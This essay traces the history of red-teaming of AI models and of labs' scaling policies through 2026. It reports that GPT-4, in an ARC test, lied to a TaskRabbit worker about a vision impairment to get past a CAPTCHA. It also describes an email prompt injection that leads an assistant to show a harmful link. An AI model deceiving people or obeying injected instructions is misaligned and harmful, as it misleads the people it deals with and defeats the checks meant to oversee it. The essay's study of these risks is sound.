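Red-teaming is older than computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, American military planners had a "red team" play the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their security.

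The early safety researchers did not originate red-teaming, but they may have changed how soon labs applied it to AI models, who did the testing and what the testers looked for. Security staff at Microsoft, chatbot researchers at Facebook and AI ethics researchers were also attacking AI systems to find their faults.

### A security team at Microsoft

In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI Red Team to think like attackers and look for failures in the company's AI systems. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, works on machine learning and security (Berkman Klein Center profile, *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*). The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). At first it looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool an older kind of machine-learning model, as a scammer might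 disguise a fake web page to get past a filter.

In 2020 Microsoft released a free tool for testing the security of AI systems. It also published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning with MITRE, a non-profit that maintains similar catalogues for computer security. In 2021 Microsoft's red team still focused on the security of applications. The team spent more time on harmful content as Microsoft built products on large language models, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

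Microsoft says it founded the team as a security project, and it first invested in OpenAI a year later. This is good evidence that a large software company would have red-teamed its AI without prompting from the early safety researchers. It is weaker evidence about what such a company would have tested for, because Microsoft's team began testing for harmful content only after the labs had.

### Offensive chatbots and biased systems

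Academic researchers had been attacking machine-learning models since about 2014 with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. Many were images with changes too small for a person to notice, or strings of text that made no sense. These attacks revealed a weakness in the models but gave researchers little idea of what ordinary people trying to cause trouble might type to a chatbot. In 2016, Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after such people got it to post offensive messages.

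In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Facebook researchers Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a program that detected offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, to write offensive messages that the program would mark as safe. They retrained the program on the messages it had wrongly marked as safe, asked people to beat the new version, and repeated the process for three rounds of 1,000 messages each.

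The attackers soon stopped swearing, since the detector already caught it. Only about 3% of the first-round attacks contained profanity, compared with 18% of messages from people asked only to write something offensive. The attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

After three rounds, the retrained detector scored 67.6 out of 100 on the attacks, while a detector trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. The score reflects both how well a detector catches offensive messages and how well it avoids flagging harmless ones. The comparison favours the retrained detector because the test attacks came from the same process as its training data. On ordinary offensive messages, the other detector scored higher, 88.0 to 83.7.

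By August 2019, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook were using the basic cycle of attack and repair, though the company had no early safety team like those at DeepMind or OpenAI. They took the method from a contest in writing secure programs and mentioned Tay as an example of the danger. In 2021, Facebook researchers published about 5,000 conversations in which people tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

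AI ethics researchers were also testing whether systems treated one group worse than another. No single conversation can reveal this, so testers have to compare many results. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, found racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Such bias tests later became part of red-teaming at the labs.

### The labs' policy staff ask for red teams

In April 2020, nearly 60 people from labs, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their promises with evidence. The report recommended that organisations developing AI run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools. Two of the five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, worked at OpenAI, as did several other contributors, including Jack Clark and Amanda Askell.

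The report argued that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. It also called for a professional community of red-teamers from different companies, which could spread the cost and help smaller developers. The report acknowledged that a growing number of industry labs already had red teams, so in recommending red-teaming it was promoting an existing practice.

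The 2020 report's wording seems to have spread further than its plan for a community. The report defined a red-team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by "dedicated 'red teams'". An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", most often by "dedicated 'red teams'". The definitions are too similar to be a coincidence, although both could have copied an older text on computer security. OpenAI's policy staff helped write the report, so if officials borrowed from it, those staff indirectly helped write the American government's definition.

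### One model attacks another

In February 2022 DeepMind automated the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with Microsoft's admission that it had made "a critical oversight" with Tay. The researchers thought manual testing would always miss things, because writing test questions is slow and expensive.

In their method, one language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a third model, trained to recognise offensive language, picked out the bad answers. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. With only a short prompt to guide it, the first model wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply.

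The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for drawing offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had favoured asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which often drew offensive replies. That result may satisfy a tester who wants to know how often an attack can succeed, but finding everything that can go wrong requires variety. To preserve some variety, the researchers penalised the questioner for straying too far from its starting point, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

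The same approach uncovered other faults. In 1,709 replies the chatbot repeated passages from its training data, and it sometimes gave out real telephone numbers, including a suicide helpline, in the wrong context. The researchers also had a model suggest groups of people to ask about, and found that the chatbot was ruder about some groups than others. Simple text searches found the copied passages and the telephone numbers. The findings about offensive replies, including those about groups, depended on a model that DeepMind had trained on Facebook's 2021 conversations to detect such replies. Perez and colleagues warned that flaws in that model could leave some kinds of failure undetected.

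The study also had links to the early safety teams. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, supervised it. By September its lead author, Ethan Perez, had also co-written a study at Anthropic.

### What 324 people did to Anthropic's models

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks.

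The researchers compared models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, with four degrees of protection. A separate model, trained on the attackers' choices, scored how harmless each reply was.

| Protection | How it worked | Result on the harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | One sample conversation to imitate | No clear change with size |
| Prompting | Fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Little better than almost no protection |
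| Selection | The model wrote 16 replies and showed the two least harmful | Hard to attack at every size, often because it was evasive |
| Training from human feedback | Reinforcement learning to raise the score | Harder to attack as the model grew |

The last row was the main finding, and it was encouraging for a company that planned to build larger models. But it depends on a score that the model had been trained to maximise. When the researchers used the attackers' own ratings instead, they found no clear trend with model size. Raters also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, with agreement of only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

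Crowdworkers also had limits as attackers. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to earn money faster. None tried to get the models to write harmful computer code. The researchers could not tell whether an answer about explosives was dangerous, because neither they nor the workers necessarily had the expertise, so they suggested asking specialists.

Ganguli and colleagues complained that they had red-teamed "in isolation", without shared norms on how to do it or what to publish. Most organisations had good reason to keep such results private because they were embarrassing. Clark, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were among the authors, so people from the early safety teams were trying to start a norm. Facebook had already set a precedent for publishing attacks, which Anthropic cited when it considered whether to release its own.

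### Forty-one experts and GPT-4

OpenAI began using outside experts for red-teaming in 2022, with its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The testers found a type of request that got past the filter against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

That August the company started recruiting experts for GPT-4. *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives their number as 41. They came from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, computer security, disinformation, fairness, law, education and AI alignment research. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had engaged more than 50 experts. Neither document explains the difference.

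OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It guessed which areas carried the most risk, had people test them and adjusted its priorities. It gave the experts early versions of the model and later versions with safeguards under development, so they could test the model's abilities and its safeguards. OpenAI generally asks its red-teamers to record each prompt and reply, along with the type and severity of the problem, and it can turn these records into automated tests for later models.

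The clearest change was in chemistry. An early version of GPT-4 gave an expert a procedure for making a dangerous chemical. OpenAI collected extra training data on such requests, and the version it launched in March 2023 refused them. Overall, GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that improvement came from all of OpenAI's safety training, and nobody has measured how much the experts contributed. Users could still get around the safeguards. OpenAI also noted that taking part did not imply endorsing the launch.

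Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and tested it separately. More than 20 of its own specialists, in fields from law to engineering, explored the model without safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product Microsoft was building on it, in weekly sessions. Within weeks of Bing Chat's release in February 2023, the public found serious faults, including insults and threats to users, that the testers had either missed or not managed to get fixed.

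### What the safety staff changed

Attacking AI models to find their faults would be normal in 2026 even without the early safety researchers. Microsoft and Facebook had each started by 2019 for their own reasons, and every company had seen from Tay what could happen to a chatbot that nobody had attacked before release. Microsoft would almost certainly have tested Bing Chat regardless of what OpenAI did.

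The safety staff probably sped up automated red-teaming, but not by much. In 2021 another group had already trained a model to write test questions, although it needed about 50,000 examples written by people. DeepMind's 2022 study did without those examples, and as language models improved, somebody else would probably have tried this within a year or two. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming in which models learn by playing against each other, still cites the DeepMind study.

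Their largest effect was on what red-teamers look for. Facebook's attackers wanted offensive language and Microsoft's early team wanted security flaws, problems that quickly embarrass a company or cost it money. OpenAI asked its experts whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon, and whether it might seek power, a question few product managers would have thought of in 2022. Krueger, a lead author of the 2020 report, also helped lead the work on GPT-4's system card. Microsoft consulted national-security specialists about GPT-4 too, but it was testing OpenAI's model and started two months after OpenAI had begun recruiting, so this does not show that a company would have arrived at this kind of test independently.

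In 2023 Anthropic extended red-teaming by spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its models could help someone cause biological harm. Such tests later became the basis of scaling policies. Government pressure might eventually have led companies to start them, but the safety staff clearly shaped red-teaming by adding these tests, and probably made them happen sooner.

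### Thousands of hackers in Las Vegas

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,500 hackers attacked eight language models from different companies, according to Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023). One challenge was to make a model confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to get it to reveal a made-up credit card number.

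CSET thought the contest was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing, but a poor guide to what red-teaming means. The contestants mostly typed prompts, while a traditional red team tries to break into a system as a real attacker would, and that attacker might prefer to steal the model or corrupt its training data. CSET reported that even some of the organisers admitted their use of the term was ambiguous.

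### Is it security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Gopher. They differed in purpose, in who did the testing and in how much the companies disclosed. Only half of the published accounts gave examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. The paper concluded that red-teaming could be useful, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

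Siva Kumar defends the broad use of the word. He told Susanna Ray, writing for Microsoft's news site, that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin". This is a reasonable way to organise a team, since one person may find all three kinds of fault in an afternoon. But a customer or regulator who hears that a company has "red-teamed" a model can't tell whether 40 specialists spent months on it or a few contractors spent a day. The safety staff are partly to blame, because they took a security term and applied it to almost any attempt to draw out a bad answer.

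The Frontier Model Forum writes in its case studies that DeepMind's methods generated about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. DeepMind's paper reports only tens of thousands of offensive replies, so the Forum seems to have confused the number of questions asked with the number that drew offensive replies.

Other critics argue that testers focus too much on the model and too little on the system around it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a project from the start, including whether it needs AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point to a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional cyber red-teaming. A real attacker would use whichever kind of attack was easier, but none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described a conventional attack on the software around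 one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. If a scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions, the assistant may obey them and show the user a harmful link. Depending on where it leads, the link might install malware or steal the user's data. They warn that attacks designed for a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's other software will probably miss important flaws.

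Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They answer that attackers ignore this difference. They are right about theft and fraud. But someone who wants advice on making a poison needs only the model's answer, so testing the model covers most of that risk. Testers have also begun to look beyond the model. In March 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a red-team exercise on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *GPT-Red* cites that exercise along with recent work on agents that browse the web.

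The most serious complaint about red-teaming is that a company can run the tests, read the results and launch anyway. Majumdar and colleagues write that without a process for turning findings into fixes, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams decide how to deal with them. In 2023 Microsoft promised independent red-teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment, but that promise doesn't commit it to any particular response if the tests go badly.

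Testing improved DALL-E 2's filter and GPT-4's answers about chemistry before the public saw either product, and critics who call the whole practice theatre overlook this. But in both cases OpenAI could fix the problem and keep to its plan. Neither case shows what the company would have done about a fault it could not fix in time, and the experts had no power to delay a release.

Despite these complaints, red-teaming has strong support among people who follow the field. In a survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, which Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that labs trying to build AGI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This norm calls for testing but doesn't specify which results should stop a launch. Labs began writing rules for that into their scaling policies in 2023.

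## Where did scaling policies come from, and how did they spread?

A scaling policy is a lab's attempt to decide in advance how it will respond if a model's test results are bad. It consists of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, the lab must have specified safeguards in place before it continues work. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023.

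To write such a policy, a lab has to do five things:

1. Name a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which present safeguards are no longer enough.
3. Test models for the ability at fixed intervals.
4. List the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs.
5. Say what happens if a model gets there before the safeguards do. Usually, the lab promises to stop.

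METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* explains why people who disagree about how close the danger from AI is might accept the same rule, which halts a lab if it fails certain tests. Some expect a lab to fail the tests soon, while others expect it to pass them for years.

### The biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

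| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security against terrorists and criminals; red-teaming that finds no catastrophic misuse |
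| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Anthropic promised to define the level before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it made a biological attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did. The comparison excluded rival companies' models, because otherwise each company could have excused a dangerous model by pointing to the others.

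The tests had to measure what a model was capable of, even if it normally refused to help. Someone who stole the model could cheaply remove the training that made it refuse, so Anthropic counted anything the model could do after extra work that cost up to 1% as much as its original training.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold margin, so that the tests would flag a model before it became dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the tests flag it at 10. A model with 9 units passes, and the next test comes at 36 units, where the model is flagged well short of 60. This works only if the designers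 have judged the margin correctly and the dangerous ability doesn't appear suddenly.

Once a model triggered the warning tests, Anthropic could continue training it only with ASL-3 security, under which terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal the model and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume if it found that the tests had been too cautious and wrote better ones. If the model had already passed the threshold they were meant to warn of, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

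Releasing the model also required that world-class experts fail to get dangerous help from the finished product after trying for dozens of hours on each subject.

Anthropic had not yet worked out the plan's biological tests. For self-copying, it listed five sample tasks, and a model that completed at least half of them, with ten tries at each, would set off the alarm. For biological weapons, it had only a description of the danger and a promise to develop tests with experts. Biological risk proved hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had already switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

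### Christiano and ARC Evals

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Its testing team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before the model's launch in March 2023. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could survive without human help by earning money, copying itself to new computers and avoiding shutdown. The testers connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

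ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and copying itself. The result was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have access to the final version, which was better in some relevant ways.

ARC's question stayed in use longer than its result. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) called the ability ARC had tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation". Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all included a version of it in their first scaling policies, though few companies would have thought of it as a product fault.

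In May 2023 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities published much of the reasoning behind scaling policies in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). They listed nine dangerous abilities to test for, including weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, and wrote that sufficiently worrying results should lead a lab to delay or pause training. They also advised labs not to promise customers firm release dates, because that would make a pause harder. Christiano, Jack Clark and Allan Dafoe were among the 21 authors.

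When Anthropic (2023) announced its scaling policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired it, although ARC Evals did not publish that framework until a week later. Anthropic's account is fairly reliable, since a company gains little by crediting an outside group for its flagship policy. METR credits Christiano with much of the framework's content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

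Anthropic contributed the safety levels. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) recalled that he had devised them himself, written several drafts from scratch and spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months.

The people involved had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had once been OpenAI's entire safety team, and Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

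Other industries had used similar if-then rules for decades. Laboratories need stricter precautions for deadlier germs, and American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale.

Anthropic's scaling policy was unusual because it applied to training as well as release. Anthropic treated merely possessing some models as dangerous because someone might steal them, whereas a car maker can keep an unsafe prototype in a garage without endangering the public. The policy also had to cover systems nobody had built, while the strictest biosafety level deals with germs that already exist.

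### OpenAI and DeepMind follow

OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. The document acknowledged other organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to ARC Evals' page. Aleksander Madry, who led the work, wanted to replace speculation with measurement. "We really need to have science," he said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

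OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Its biological threshold was more specific than Anthropic's. A model counted as high-risk if, for example, it gave meaningful help that let someone who had taken an introductory university biology course create a known threat. After safeguards, every rating had to be medium or below for OpenAI to release a model, and high or below for it to continue developing one.

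DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. Dafoe had helped write the May 2023 paper.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons and hacking; self-copying | Weapons; hacking; persuasion; autonomy | Biological weapons; hacking; autonomy; AI research |
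| How it rated them | One level for the whole model | Four levels for each danger | Seven thresholds across the four dangers |
| Effective compute between tests | Grows 4 times | Grows 2 times | Grows 6 times |

The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness framework* is the source for OpenAI's testing interval, and the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* is the source for DeepMind's. DeepMind's first autonomy threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers, which was very close to what ARC had tested for in GPT-4.

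Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two. The dates, OpenAI's link to ARC Evals and the shared concern with self-copying support this, though government pressure was also growing. In July 2023 the White House announced safety promises from leading AI companies, and OpenAI presented its framework partly as a way of keeping those promises.

### From Seoul to the statute books

Politicians took up the idea within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. METR cites a speech by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator, probably Scott Wiener. Wiener later wrote SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Before hosting the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked companies for their policies on "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which urged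 all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Until then, only three labs had published one, and DeepMind had done so only days earlier. Each company also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This commitment adopted the three labs' if-then rule but did not specify the details. Meta and xAI, which had no early safety teams of this kind, published frameworks after making the promise.

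Smaller companies wrote policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions Magic, a company building AI for programming, which promised not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous abilities and putting protections in place.

Legislators then copied different parts of the form:

- **The EU's Code of Practice (July 2025)** is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide in advance which risks are acceptable. They give the framework to the EU's AI Office and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.
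- **California's SB 53 (September 2025)** makes the framework itself compulsory for large developers. The catastrophes it covers include an AI model helping to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control, both familiar from the labs' policies.
- **New York's RAISE Act (December 2025)** also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

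The European code is closest to the original because it includes a rule for when to stop. California copied the document but lets each company set its own stopping rule.

### The quarrel of October 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. When scaling policies appeared that autumn, people who feared advanced AI disagreed about whether the policies were a practical route to a pause or a way to avoid one.

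Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause should say what would end it, and that a scaling policy does so. He also thought companies would more readily agree to give up future profits than present ones, and that governments could more easily turn a rule into law once most of the industry had accepted it. He admitted a large gap in that researchers could reliably test what a model was able to do, but not what it would try to do. He wanted the policies to state openly that tests for the latter did not exist yet.

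Karnofsky's case in *We're Not Ready* (2023) was more reluctant, because he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if people developed such systems soon. But he worried that a campaign for a pause would produce only a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their methods and then race ahead. He thought people who saw the danger as small or distant might still accept a conditional pause. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage.

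Siméon Campos, who had spent months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In risk management, people normally decide first how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, then look systematically for everything that could cause it. Anthropic had done neither. Campos pointed out that ASL-3 security would not reliably keep a determined state from stealing a model, yet Anthropic had given no estimate of the possible consequences. He also objected to a clause that let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. He suggested the humbler name "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

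The angriest reply came from Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and a co-author who signed as Gabe. They wrote that many safety researchers privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly promoted scaling policies because they seemed achievable. They called this lying and argued that it made people who did call for a stop look like a fringe. They also argued that companies were using Christiano's proposal to make continued scaling look safe. One reader objected that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15.

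That same month, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause at once. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that a company causing even a 1% chance of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. He said he would have serious doubts about scaling policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

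The criticism had some immediate effect. In September, ARC Evals had called scaling policies "one of the most promising paths forward" on a page reproduced in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. On 26 October, after feedback from readers, it edited the page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Campos's objections have held up well. Anthropic later found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and Google DeepMind's update (2025) added two of the steps he had said were missing, systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable. His alternative also had a weakness. Nobody in 2023 could calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers can for a reactor accident, so the numbers might have given false confidence.

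The claim that the policies displaced a pause is harder to support. No major government was close to imposing one in 2023, and the two most prominent advocates of scaling policies outside the labs said publicly that month that they would prefer a pause in an ideal world. But Hubinger's hope for binding rules has come only partly true. A reviewer of his post wrote in early 2025 that the policies would be "pauses done right" only if regulation enforced them. The American laws passed since then do not require a lab to pause.

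### Would regulators have written the same rules?

Biosafety and nuclear law already had if-then rules, so regulators could have come up with one for AI without Christiano. But European regulators were taking a different approach. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that the draft AI Act classed AI systems largely by use, with strict rules for those in sensitive settings. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do great harm even in a setting that looked harmless.

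Even without scaling policies, the EU would probably have written some rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT. The obvious source was ordinary risk management, which Campos and others were already adapting to AI in European standards bodies. Large developers might then have had to list hazards, estimate their likelihood and report what they had done about them. Such rules would have covered much of what scaling policies cover, perhaps better, but they might well have left out capability thresholds, tests for self-copying and a pause in training.

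The influence of the labs' policies is clearer in California, where the legislature pointed to their existing frameworks when it passed SB 53. It is much easier to require companies to publish something they already publish. The legislature had passed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Without the labs' policies, California might have passed a different law or none at all.

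There is little evidence that anyone else would have developed scaling policies in the same form independently. The White House promises of July 2023 came two months before Anthropic's policy and included tests for self-replication, but ARC had already tested GPT-4 for that ability, so they are not an independent case. The companies at Seoul had three labs' frameworks to copy. The case for crediting the early safety researchers is therefore stronger for scaling policies than for staged release or red-teaming, at least for policies that combine capability thresholds with a promise to stop training.

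However, Christiano developed the framework at a non-profit, and he might have done so even if he had never worked at OpenAI. The early teams more clearly influenced its adoption. Former OpenAI safety staff founded the first company to adopt the framework, and its chief executive wrote drafts of the policy himself. Without that company, OpenAI might have been first, since it had already invited ARC to test GPT-4, but it would probably have acted later and been less willing to promise a pause.

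## Did the norms hold when they became costly?

It is easy for a lab to follow a scaling policy until one of its models comes close to a threshold, and to keep a promise to fund safety research while there are enough computers for everyone. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the point where keeping such promises would mean giving up computing power, time or their competitive position.

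### OpenAI's promises to its safety staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

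It is hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the promise had no yearly schedule. The company could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and said it would catch up by the fourth. It dissolved the team after ten months, so nobody would ever find out whether it would have caught up. Even Leike, who ran the team and was one of the best-known early safety researchers, could not get the company to deliver what it had promised.

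The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. Until then, the people most likely to know about a broken safety promise had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed his team, which worked on preparing for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

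### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had loosened its scaling policy before. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the range of thieves those safeguards had to stop by excluding all sophisticated insiders. Both changes were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but each brought the rule closer to what the company was able to do.

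Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, compares it with the earlier rules.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
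| If rivals are less careful | Start from strict safeguards and perhaps loosen them | Start from weaker safeguards and strengthen them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work on published safety goals, once AI progress doubles in speed |
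| Public reporting | Mainly reports on each model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain at least that level of protection against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Anthropic publishes its safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals are not binding.

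On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the AI research threshold. Dropping the threshold just as its models approached it gave outsiders reason to suspect that Anthropic was dodging its own rule, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the report it published for Opus 4.6 covered much of the same ground as the threshold.

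### The company's reasons

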